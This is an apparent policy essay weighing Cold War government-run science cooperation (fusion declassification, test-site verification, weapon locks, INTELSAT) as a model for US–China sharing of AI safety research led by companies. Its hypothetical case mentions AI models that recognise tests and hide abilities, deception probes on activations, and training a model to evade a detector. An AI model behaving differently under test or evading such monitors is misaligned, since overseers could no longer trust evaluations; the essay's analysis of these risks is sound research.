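# Private companies, frontier AI and the Cold War model of state-run science cooperation

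## The claim that AI breaks with Cold War science cooperation

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union prepared for war with each other but still did some scientific work together, run by governments and national academies. Today companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many researchers want the United States, China and other countries to share research on making those systems safe. Cold War science cooperation is an obvious precedent, but a common objection is that it is a bad one because a government cannot promise a company's work as it can the work of its own laboratories.

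### Frontier AI and safety research

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the research that produces them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering scientific questions or working through a long assignment with little supervision. Any fixed definition becomes outdated as models improve, but California's lawmakers needed one. Their Senate Bill 53 counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier models by capability alone. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led that report, and staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed. Some borderline models would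 meet only one of the two definitions, but Chinese and Western writers clearly have roughly the same systems in mind, which is the minimum a joint agenda would need.

AI safety research studies what frontier AI models might do wrong, or help people do wrong, and how to prevent it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use and preparing society for failures. Researchers might test, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether a human operator could notice and stop an AI agent that had begun to work around its instructions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability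 could go unnoticed before release. Outside researchers need close access to a model to study that problem, and the company decides who gets it unless the model has been published.

A shared safety agenda is a list of such problems that parties in several countries agree to work on, separately or together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties agree on common goals and pursue them independently, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. Its example of coordination is a statement that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, which affirmed shared aims but set up no joint work. Its example of collaboration is a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model by the US and UK AI safety institutes, both government bodies. Even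 this collaboration between two close allies depended on a company granting access to its model.

Coordination would let a company continue its own safety research, perhaps reporting its progress occasionally, while collaboration could involve providing data, staff time and access to unreleased models.

### Kissinger and Allison's version

Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison gave the claim its classic form in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They turned to nuclear history for guidance on AI and then listed three differences between the two technologies. They put this one first: governments led the development of nuclear technology, whereas entrepreneurs, technologists and companies drive AI. Firms such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were far ahead of anything comparable in government, they wrote, and were fighting one another for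 the lead. As those firms weigh risks against rewards, national interests are "certain to be underweighted". (Their other two differences were that software is harder to count and inspect than warheads, and that AI moves too fast for the decades of negotiation that arms control took.)

Kissinger and Allison offer little support for the word "certain" beyond the competition itself. A few paragraphs later they credit the leading companies with recognising duties to the country and to humanity as well as to shareholders, and they welcome a joint pledge on safety that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023. The two passages are compatible, since a company may accept a duty and still give it too little weight when a competitor is close behind. But in that case, how much companies underweight their duties depends partly on what governments do.

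Kissinger and Allison wanted governments to mandate safeguards, including stress tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model. They also proposed that the American and Chinese presidents set up an advisory group of AI scientists from both countries. The group would be modeled on "Track II" diplomacy, in which individuals from rival states talk without their governments' formal endorsement. So the claim's best-known proponents still supported cooperation, and they thought that the lessons of the nuclear era, suitably adapted, were the best guidance available.

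Other writers also contrast the role of private companies in AI with state control of nuclear technology. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Military uses dominated the debate over governing nuclear technology, and states made the decisions with little chance for private parties to take part, whereas commercial uses have driven AI. Vermeer concluded that AI resembles all four technologies in some ways but closely matches none of them. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists the dominance of private industry among the differences consistently raised in them. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, report that firms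 built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

These writers agree about the difference but draw various lessons from it. Hatz argues that a historical comparison can be useful without a close likeness, because it supplies concepts, warnings about what failed, and precedents for bold proposals. Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities, but they still want Washington and Beijing to share safety technology. Their precedent is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps anyone without the right code from using a nuclear weapon. The United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues say this happened because both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation and because the early locks were simple enough to explain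 without giving away weapons secrets. They do not mention who owned the designs, presumably because that was never in doubt, whereas any equivalent lock for AI may well belong to a company.

### The argument in four premises

Most of these authors mention the role of companies as one item in a list of differences, and most have arms control or regulation in mind. Applied to joint research and written out in full, the argument goes like this:

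1. The bodies that ran the Cold War's joint programmes could release secrets, fund work and promise that laboratories would take part.
2. Frontier AI research sits mainly in companies.
3. Secrecy, owners' interests and export law restrain those companies from sharing it.
4. Governments lack the power over companies that they had over their own laboratories.

Therefore the Cold War programmes are a poor model for shared AI safety research.

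The historical premise is about what governments were able to do, which is different from what they were willing to do. Vermeer describes the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which placed nuclear material and related technical information under a government commission. That is about as much control over a field of research as a democracy has ever taken in peacetime. The same act banned the exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy. State ownership gave the government the power to share research, but for some years it used that power to forbid sharing. A fair comparison between companies and Cold War governments therefore has to include the governments' reluctance to share.

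The claim that companies do most frontier research can largely be checked by counting. But the conclusion depends on a narrower claim, that the *safety* research worth sharing also takes place in companies or at least requires their help. Much of it does neither. American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and since 2017 China has supplied American AI safety researchers with more co-authors than any other foreign country. Where academics can study a problem on models that anyone may download, governments don't have to commit companies to anything. The argument has force where the work needs unreleased models or knowledge that only the companies' staff have.

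The premise about restraints groups together quite different kinds of obstacles. A company can waive its own secrecy if it sees a reason to. Owners may agree to share if they fear an accident more than they fear a competitor. Governments control export law, so a government that wants a joint study can permit the exports the study requires. If anything, export law is evidence that governments have power over AI companies, which is in tension with the next premise.

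The argument depends mostly on that last premise, about government power. If a government can require, pay or press a company to take part, then secrecy and owners' interests become problems that somebody has to resolve. If it cannot, it can sign an agreement but have nothing to contribute. Governments almost certainly have *less* power over companies than they had over their own laboratories, but the conclusion needs them to have *too little*, which is harder to establish. Klyman and Piliero point to the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries answerable for what their commercial entities do in space and so gives each government a reason to keep its companies in line. In AI, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary as of early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal duties.

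### What a company might commit to

Committing a company means making its participation something other parties can rely on, whether through its own promise, inducements or a legal duty. How hard this is depends heavily on what the company is supposed to do.

A standard for the company's own conduct is the easiest thing to secure. A developer might commit to testing every new model for dangerous abilities and holding back any that crosses a stated threshold. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated plans of roughly this kind in 2025. Such a standard is coordination in the terms above. It somewhat limits a company's freedom of action but doesn't require it to share knowledge, and competitors in different countries can adopt the same one without meeting.

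Disclosure requires more of both sides. The company cannot take back the test results, incident reports or technical method it hands over, and the recipient has to trust that the disclosure is complete. Companies already routinely publish results of their pre-release tests, but a company that chooses what to publish can leave out whatever would help a rival.

Joint research is harder still. It takes researchers, computing power and sometimes access to unreleased models, possibly for months, and nobody can specify the results in advance. Partners also learn how the other side works, which may be worth more to a competitor than the findings. Contributions are hard to enforce too, because checking whether a company's scientists offered their best ideas is much less straightforward than checking whether a report arrived on time.

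This ranking is rough, because the subject matters too. Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on shared protocols and ways to verify claims about AI systems than on infrastructure or evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do). The risks also vary between evaluations. A technique for drawing out a model's full abilities may help a rival improve its own model, while a test for false or biased answers may reveal nothing sensitive. A joint study of bias could well be easier to arrange than the disclosure of a single test for hacking skill.

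### A test case

In a hypothetical case, a US company has an unpublished method for detecting deception in AI models. The US government has promised the Chinese government a joint study of such methods, and the company had no part in the promise.

The case is invented, and the promise in it goes further than anything the two governments agreed at their September 2026 summit. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They also founded a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (both sides' wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), which officials can do without any company's help.

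In this field, a model is deceptive when it misleads despite having the correct information. This differs from hallucination, in which a model that lacks the right answer invents one, and from sycophancy, in which it echoes its user's mistakes. Many detectors look for traces of deception in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A typical detector, called a probe, is a small classifier trained to separate honest answers from deceptive ones using those numbers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that the basic methods often fail on types of lies they were not trained on, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. A method without this weakness would be valuable to every developer, and to any government that wonders whether a model behaved well in testing only because it recognised the test.

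Both governments would have good reason to want the study, since a deceptive model is dangerous wherever it runs. The company might still hesitate, because explaining the method could reveal how it builds its models. A developer who knows how a detector works could perhaps train a model to evade it. The company may also be counting on the method to win customers who need reliable systems. The US government cannot declassify the method, because it never classified it. It also does not employ the people who understand the method, and may know little more than that it exists.

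Washington has promised a joint study, in which the company's staff and Chinese researchers would try the detector on both countries' models and work out together why it fails when it does. The company could offer less. It could promise to run the detector on its own models before release, which would give Beijing somewhat safer American models but teach it nothing about how to check Chinese ones. It could also hand over a description of the method, but Chinese researchers would then have to make it work on models with different internals.

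## How Cold War governments declassified, paid for and committed research

In the hypothetical case, a government promised a method that belonged to somebody else. Cold War governments mostly offered what they already controlled. The argument's historical premise is that this control let them release secrets, fund work and promise that laboratories would take part. The historical record largely supports this premise, although the American government often worked through a private academy, and both superpowers tended to have the power to cooperate for years before they used it.

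### Releasing fusion research

Controlled fusion joins light atomic nuclei, as a hydrogen bomb does, but slowly enough to run a power station. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all began work on it in secret. According to Time's *Soviet-Controlled Fusion*, physicists and industrialists were learning little about the subject in the spring of 1956 because the US Atomic Energy Commission kept all of it "rigidly secret" and the British kept their programme secret too.

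The Soviet Union was the first to release its fusion research. Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet bomb project, came to Britain that April with the Soviet leaders Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin. On 25 April he lectured at Harwell, the centre of British atomic research, on Soviet attempts to produce fusion by sending very large electric currents through a gas. The current's magnetic field squeezes and heats the gas. Kurchatov warned that neutrons, the expected sign of success, could come from these experiments even when the gas as a whole was far too cool. The lecture's introduction gave much of the credit to a colleague, Lev Artsimovich, according to *60 years ago*, an article by ITER, today's international fusion project. A scientist travelling with Khrushchev could hardly have given such a lecture without approval, so it amounted to an official release.

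Western governments took longer. A week later, the Labour MP William Warbey asked the minister R. A. Butler whether Britain's Atomic Energy Authority could now publish equivalent information (Hansard, 1956), a question he could put to a minister because the Authority was a public body. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made information in this field secret by default until the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it posed no undue risk to national security. Laboratories could neither publish without the Commission's decision nor prevent it. Many American officials suspected that the lecture was a ruse to make politically naive physicists give away secrets, as ITER recounts, and more than two years passed before full release.

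British secrecy extended into private industry. The electrical manufacturer AEI had its own fusion programme, but the UK Atomic Energy Authority's history *Fusion research in the UK 1945–1960* describes it as subsidiary to Harwell's work and run on a Harwell contract. Some years earlier, the physicist James Chadwick had arranged extra money for research on electrical discharges at the Metropolitan-Vickers company without telling the scientist concerned why. So the government could keep control of a secret even when a company employed the researchers, presumably because the government was paying for the work.

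By January 1958 the American and British governments had released much of their fusion research. That month British scientists announced that ZETA, a large machine at Harwell, had probably achieved fusion. They had made the mistake Kurchatov had warned about, and they withdrew the claim within months. ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018) presents the fiasco as showing why fusion research had to come out of secrecy. If more outside physicists had had access to the details, they might have caught the error sooner.

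On 30 August 1958, the United States and Britain announced that they were declassifying the rest of their fusion programmes. The announcement was made in Geneva by the heads of their delegations to a United Nations conference. Lewis Strauss, who had recently stepped down as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, led the US delegation. He and his British counterpart predicted that openness would help research but warned that useful power might still need "many years' sustained effort", according to The Press' *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* (1958). The conference opened two days later. About 5,000 scientists, officials and observers attended, and ITER's *Two weeks in September, 1958* calls the fusion disclosures its main attraction. The American laboratories sent exhibits as well as papers, and key fusion staff spent much of their time that summer preparing the exhibits,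 setting them up in Geneva and taking them down.

This release of secret research was about as complete as any government has made, and the officials who made it needed nobody else's consent. They also gave up rather little. By 1958 politicians had accepted that fusion was still basic science and posed no military or strategic threat, and no country was close to a working reactor. A company might well publish a method too, once it expected no further gain from keeping it secret. The episode shows that governments had the authority to release secret research, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would have released something valuable.

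The benefits took a decade to appear. In 1969 British physicists took their own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed the high temperatures that Artsimovich's group had reported in a tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic device. Laboratories elsewhere then switched to the Soviet design. ITER, which is building a very large tokamak in France, lets rival powers share the cost of fusion research, though Bucknall and colleagues note that it is nine years behind schedule.

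### Paying for exchanges

Governments need more money and staff to exchange scientists than to publish results. In January 1958 the American and Soviet governments signed a general agreement on cultural, technical and educational exchanges. The two countries' academies of sciences signed a programme of scientific visits under that agreement in July 1959.

The US National Academy of Sciences is a private society of elected members, which Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government. It had no network of laboratories and could not order anyone to go to Moscow. It relied on universities to host visitors and on the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, for most of its funds. The Soviet Academy belonged to the state and ran research institutes across the country, so its leaders could assign staff and open laboratories, within the limits party and security officials set. Either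 government could stop a visit by refusing a visa, and Soviet scientists also needed permission to leave their country.

So the American state paid for the exchange and could veto any visitor, but it did not run the programme or employ most of the scientists. The academy could also act on its own, as it did in 1980 when it suspended joint seminars with the Soviet Academy after Moscow banished the physicist Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. The premise that governments controlled Cold War cooperation therefore fits the Soviet side much better than the American one. Better-known programmes such as the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58 and the Apollo–Soyuz space flight of 1975 also ran on public money, but public funding did not always bring government control.

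The Congressional Research Service (1977) published an assessment of a US–Soviet agreement on studying the oceans. According to the assessment, scientists on both sides would "undoubtedly" have found ways to work together without the agreement, but it made cooperation easier, particularly in the Soviet Union, where it gave official standing to projects that scientists already wanted to carry out.

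The American academy's dealings with China support the same conclusion. The academy tried to revive scientific contacts in 1963 and set up a committee to do so with two other scholarly bodies in 1966. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that these efforts achieved little. Chinese officials preferred to deal with the Federation of American Scientists, which often criticised US nuclear policy. Soon after President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, the academy's committee had a programme. Roughly five delegations a year travelled in each direction between 1972 and 1977, although the two sides disagreed sharply over how many should go and what they should discuss.

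In May 1978 the committee's chair asked the director of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs, to receive a 12-member Chinese delegation. The laboratory hosted the visitors that July and kept them away from classified work. A private academy could therefore arrange a visit to a nuclear weapons laboratory, but only once both governments wanted better relations. Longer stays needed official backing as well. In 1981 a Chinese vice premier asked the Los Alamos physicist Louis Rosen whether the laboratory would take in young Chinese scientists, and Rosen first had to persuade the US government. The young scientists then worked at an accelerator for basic research that received about 1,000 outside users a year.

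### Opening the nuclear test sites

Only governments could have arranged the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union each set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site and let the other's scientists measure it with their own instruments.

The experiment was meant to settle a dispute about measurement. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited both countries' underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and a 1976 treaty applied the same limit to peaceful nuclear explosions. Doubts about verification kept both treaties out of force until 1990, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

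The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests mainly from seismic waves recorded far away. The State Department put the uncertainty of that method at a factor of two, meaning that if the Soviet Union exploded exactly 150 kilotons, 95 estimates in 100 would fall between 75 and 300. A legal test could therefore look like a gross violation. A 300-kiloton test had about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and two such tests had about one chance in 1,600 of both being measured that low, if the errors were independent. They probably weren't entirely independent, because part of the uncertainty came from the unfamiliar rock beneath the Soviet site, which would bias every estimate in the same direction.

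The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yield of nuclear tests on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into the ground close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and electrical pulses sent along it show how quickly the intact part is getting shorter. The speed of the shock wave, together with the properties of the rock, gives the yield. This avoids much of the guesswork in interpreting distant seismic signals, but it works only if a country lets foreign technicians put equipment next to its bomb.

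Political leaders had to agree before the scientists could do anything. After their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev asked American and Soviet nuclear scientists to develop ways of verifying the 1974 treaty, according to Hecker (2011), in *Adventures in scientific nuclear diplomacy*. The following year, specialists from the weapons laboratories joined diplomats in Geneva and proposed an experiment to settle how to do this, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The two foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow on 30 May 1988. According to the Center's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, people living near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, then watched a huge US Air Force transport land with equipment, and one reportedly asked whether this was war.

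The American explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. A US official told the Los Angeles Times, in *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, that it cost $25 million and had no purpose except to demonstrate the monitoring equipment. American participants had also brought back rock cores from the Soviet site, the first Soviet geological data they had seen. Knowing the rock would improve estimates of other Soviet tests. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, sat in the Nevada control room across a table from Viktor Mikhailov, the leader of the Soviet scientific team. Hecker hoped the American bomb would stay under 150 kilotons, and Mikhailov hoped the Soviet cable would work.

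The Soviet explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The White House then announced that CORRTEX had proved effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). On the morning of the Nevada test, it had said it hoped for much the same outcome (Reagan Library, 1988). So the American government had largely decided beforehand what it wanted the experiment to show. The measurements were as much a negotiating tool as a piece of research, though that doesn't make them wrong.

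They did help the negotiations. The two countries signed new verification protocols in June 1990. The US Senate approved the threshold treaty by 98 votes to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, and both treaties came into force that year. Hecker credits the experiment with clearing the last obstacles. Mikhailov thought its main result was the chance for Soviet and American nuclear physicists to get to know each other.

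Only a state could have promised an experiment like this, because it needed a nuclear bomb, a secret test site, military aircraft and officials with the authority to let an enemy's weapons scientists in. Private seismologists had already recorded signals in the Soviet Union, but they could not offer to explode a bomb beside a rival's cable. Both governments had everything they needed in 1974 but took 14 years to use it, by most accounts because the politics changed only after Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

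In *Discussions in scientific nuclear diplomacy*, a letter replying to Hecker's article, DeVolpi (2012) recalled that during the Cold War the American weapons laboratories had "formidably and systematically" opposed the kind of contacts Hecker later championed. Even a laboratory that works almost entirely for the government may lobby against cooperation, and its experts are the people officials ask whether cooperation would be safe. This somewhat weakens the contrast with companies.

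### When a safety device is hard to explain

The permissive action link, a lock for nuclear weapons, shows the technical limits of state control. Washington shared its basic design with Moscow in the early 1960s, when the locks were simple. Engineers later built them much more deeply into a weapon's electronics, so a useful discussion of how to fit one could reveal a good deal about the weapon.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding turned this observation into a more general argument in a 2024 study of American nuclear safety cooperation, and its failures, with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. As Hatz summarises it, the outcome depended largely on how complex the technology was and how far the two sides trusted each other. A country can share a simple device by describing it, but a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work together, and each side risks exposing sensitive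 information. State ownership removes one obstacle, because the government can authorise its engineers to talk, but they still have to explain a safety feature without revealing the design of the weapon around it.

The United States refused China's request for the same technology. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos who had since run General Atomics, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur in the early 1980s as a private citizen. Chinese specialists there asked for help with permissive action links, and Agnew took the request home. According to Hecker, Energy Department officials said that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reading is questionable, since the treaty mainly stops nuclear powers from helping countries without nuclear weapons to get them, and China had been a nuclear power since 1964. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. By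 1994, Los Alamos staff suspected that China had got help with the locks from Russia instead.

A government therefore shared the idea with its main enemy and two decades later refused it to a country it was on better terms with. It controlled the technology both times. The later locks were more complex, which may explain part of the difference, but the officials gave a legal reason, and Hecker's account doesn't show whether they had weighed the technical risk.

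### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

After the Cold War, the American weapons laboratories started exchanges with their counterparts in Russia and China. The programmes had similar aims and involved many of the same Americans, but had very different outcomes.

American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories began cooperating in an emergency. When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, its nuclear complex employed roughly a million people and held more than 1,000 tons of weapons-usable material, much of it poorly guarded. Within about two months, the directors of the two Russian weapons design laboratories visited their American counterparts, who then travelled to the Russians' closed cities. Russia's atomic energy ministry had turned down the US government's help in securing the material, saying it had the situation under control. The laboratories made more progress. According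 to Hecker, American and Russian scientists each persuaded their own government that they could improve security without exposing the Russian sites' secrets.

The US Energy Department funded the work, and in June 1994 Hecker signed the first contracts with three Russian institutes on its behalf. Over the next 17 years, hundreds of American scientists, engineers and technicians worked beside Russians to secure and track nuclear material. After both countries signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, President Clinton allowed the laboratories to discuss how each side kept its weapons safe and reliable without testing. The technology was complex, and the joint work succeeded largely because trust had been building since 1988 and the Russians badly needed the money. The work declined in the 2000s, when Russia no longer needed the money, its security services restricted access to the sites, and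 officials on both sides added procedures.

The exchange with China started in 1994, the same year as the Russian contracts. That July, Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, sent a letter authorising contact between the American laboratories and Chinese nuclear scientists. Hecker led a team from Los Alamos to China in October. He learned that the head of the Chinese weapons academy could approve foreign visits and joint work with outside institutions, including private companies, as long as no foreign officials took part. A Chinese physicist had already advised Hecker to come as a scientist and to keep official business strictly separate.

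The Americans had less freedom. Washington told its laboratories to get approval for their contacts from an oversight group of six agencies, including the State and Defense departments and the National Security Council. Hecker had hoped to begin with basic science and work towards the safety of nuclear weapons. But the State Department limited the programme to preventing the spread of weapons and safeguarding nuclear material, and the Los Alamos scientists lost the close ties they had been building with Chinese weapons designers. Both countries' laboratories served their states, but the more authoritarian government gave its laboratory more room to make commitments, at least on paper.

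Washington's caution had some basis. Officials worried about Chinese espionage and possible links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Hecker himself thought scientific collaboration was riskier with China than with Russia, because the Chinese weapons programme was less advanced and could learn more from the Americans. In October 1994, during the week when Chinese scientists were showing the Los Alamos team around, their organisation conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur without telling the visitors. Later research linked the test to a new generation of warheads.

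The programme made slow progress. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material to Chinese officials and industry. The programme ended within a year of that demonstration. A committee of the US House of Representatives under Christopher Cox had begun investigating whether two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had given China missile technology while using Chinese rockets to launch satellites. In October 1998 the committee widened its inquiry to suspected spying at the nuclear weapons laboratories. In the resulting Cox Report, it accused China of penetrating those laboratories for decades.

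A group at Stanford University challenged the report's accuracy. Hecker considers the report's charges against the laboratories unjust, though he is not a disinterested judge, having run Los Alamos for nearly 12 years of the period in question. Whether or not the charges were sound, all scientific cooperation between the laboratories stopped in 1999, and meaningful contact did not resume until 2004. Nobody had accused the joint work on safeguards of failing. The laboratories depended on Washington for permission and money, so they could not continue by themselves once the politics changed. The American laboratories later resumed work on nuclear security with China's civilian institutes, but as of 2011 not with its weapons institutes.

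## Private firms and scientists in earlier international programmes

Los Alamos needed the federal government's money and permission, but the University of California ran it under contract and employed its scientists, including its director. Companies and private groups took part in much other Cold War science, and governments found legal ways to take responsibility for them. This is a serious objection to the argument's historical premise, because if governments regularly made commitments on behalf of people they did not employ, private ownership of AI companies is less of a break with the past than Kissinger and Allison suggested.

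### Contractors, company agreements and private seismologists

From November 1949 until 1993, a subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T ran Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. AT&T took the job at President Truman's request and did it without profit or fee. Patriotism may not have been its only motive, since the Justice Department had sued earlier in 1949 to separate AT&T from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, and the company stood to benefit from the government's goodwill. Sandia's staff worked for a company, but they needed security clearances, the Atomic Energy Act covered what they learned, and the government controlled the results.

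Sandia's engineers, who worked for an AT&T subsidiary, did much of the work on the permissive action link, the weapon lock that Washington shared with Moscow. AT&T had no say in sharing the technology because the company had never owned it.

Some American companies also made agreements directly with the Soviet state. In May 1972 the two governments signed an agreement on science and technology that encouraged such contacts. Over the next few years several dozen firms, including General Electric, Occidental Petroleum and the computer maker Control Data, signed cooperation agreements with the State Committee for Science and Technology, which coordinated Soviet civilian research. A typical agreement listed a few technical fields, provided for exchanges of information and specialists, and raised the possibility of joint research. The companies mainly wanted sales, and many of the agreements led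 to little more than visits. Companies could sign these agreements without their own government's help, but they sometimes needed its consent to carry them out, because it could block deliveries. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let Control Data sell the Soviet weather service a powerful computer, the Cyber 76.

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each country's main nuclear test site. In July, American university seismologists set up the first station at Karkaralinsk, in Kazakhstan. The US government was not a party to the agreement, and the Reagan administration opposed the complete test ban that the group hoped to show was verifiable. Americans and Soviets ran the stations together and learned how well seismic waves travel through the rock around Semipalatinsk.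 But when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it had the instruments switched off during its explosions. The group could commit its own scientists and equipment, but its access to the site depended on the Soviet leadership. Measuring an actual test at close range had to wait for the Joint Verification Experiment.

In each of these cases the private party chose to take part. An AI company might also choose to, but a government that wants to promise another country the company's participation needs some legal power over the company. Governments have tried several ways of getting that power.

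### Comsat and the satellite consortium

In the summer of 1960, AT&T told the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, that it planned to build an international satellite system. AT&T carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States and led in much of the technology. If Washington had not intervened, AT&T would probably have gained a monopoly that served only rich countries, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The Kennedy administration wanted a system that would also reach poor countries and help it compete with Moscow for their goodwill. It also did not want a telephone company conducting such politically important negotiations.

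Officials disagreed about who should own the system. The State and Justice departments preferred public ownership, while the Defense Department preferred private ownership because it expected legislation to take too long. The communications industry wanted to limit ownership to companies already in international communications, according to a March 1962 newspaper report in the Papers Past archive.

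The US Congress chose a private company, though one with unusually strong ties to the state, to represent the United States in a global satellite system. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, which Kennedy signed on 31 August, authorised a corporation "for profit" that would not be a government agency. Communications companies could buy up to half of the shares, and other investors could buy the rest. The company became known as Comsat.

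Comsat's legal duties went well beyond those of an ordinary company:

- The president appointed three of its fifteen directors and approved its articles of incorporation.
- The Federal Communications Commission approved the system's technical design, and Comsat needed its permission to borrow money or issue more shares.
- Comsat had to tell the State Department whenever it opened business negotiations with a foreign body, and the department would advise it on foreign policy.
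- If the secretary of state advised that the national interest required a link to a particular country, the commission had to start proceedings to make Comsat provide one.
- The attorney general could ask a court to stop Comsat from acting against the purposes of the act, which Congress could rewrite at any time.

An established company would probably have fought most of these terms, but Comsat had no business to protect because Congress created it as a new company. In return for accepting them, it got the American place in the global system and could buy launches from NASA, the US space agency, at cost. Investors liked the arrangement. The company raised $200 million in its first share sale and could have sold more shares.

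The international agreement had to include a private company alongside governments. It had two parts, both opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964. The UK Foreign Office published them in 1966 as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*. Governments signed the main agreement. Each government then either signed a "special agreement" on money and operations itself or designated a "communications entity, public or private" to sign it. France's government signed for itself, Britain's postmaster general signed for Britain, and the United States and Japan designated companies. Domestic law governed the relationship between a government and its designated company, so the other members needed the signatures of the American government and its company, Comsat, but did not need to know how Washington controlled Comsat.

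The members of the consortium that became INTELSAT owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what they paid. Comsat managed the system and started with 61% of the costs and votes. Countries that joined later could take at most 17% in total, and every founder's share shrank proportionally, so Comsat's could not fall below about 50.6% (61% × 0.83). (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, which looks like a mistake, since the minimum would then have been just under half.) But on fourteen listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, Comsat normally needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes.

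INTELSAT members carried out joint research and development, and the special agreement set detailed rules on who could use the results. In most new contracts, a contractor had to disclose any inventions and technical data that arose directly from the work. Every member could use them without paying royalties, but only for the shared satellite system. If a contractor built an invention it already owned into the work, the governing committee would try to obtain a right to use it on "fair and reasonable terms", and only as far as members needed it to use the new results. Inventions related to launchers were exempt from the disclosure rule. Forethought points out that a rocket able to launch a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead.

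These rules are a useful precedent for AI safety research, particularly if governments pay for new work. They would be much less useful in the case of the company with the unpublished deception detector. It developed the method with its own money before anybody proposed a joint study, so the method resembles the property a contractor brought with it. INTELSAT's members could expect to use such property on reasonable terms, but a contractor did not have to hand over everything it knew.

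The consortium launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, Comsat began to hand over the management, and the American share of the votes could no longer exceed 40%. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a small rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. So the United States had committed a company to years of joint technical work with other countries, but mostly with allies and customers. We can't tell from INTELSAT's record whether Congress would have accepted the same disclosure rules if Soviet engineers had been among the beneficiaries. I suspect not, given the exemption for launchers.

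### Who answers for a company in space

The Soviet Union objected in principle to companies operating in space. On 6 June 1962 it gave a United Nations subcommittee a draft declaration under which only states could carry out space activities (Kolosov 1997, *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*). AT&T put its own satellite, Telstar, into orbit that July on a rocket it had paid NASA to launch. A Reuters report of 1 September, the day after Kennedy signed the Comsat act, listed the main disputes between the two countries, including a Soviet demand that governments own and operate all communications satellites (*Little Accord On Space Co-operation*, Papers Past). If the United States had accepted this demand, it would have had to give up both Telstar and Comsat.

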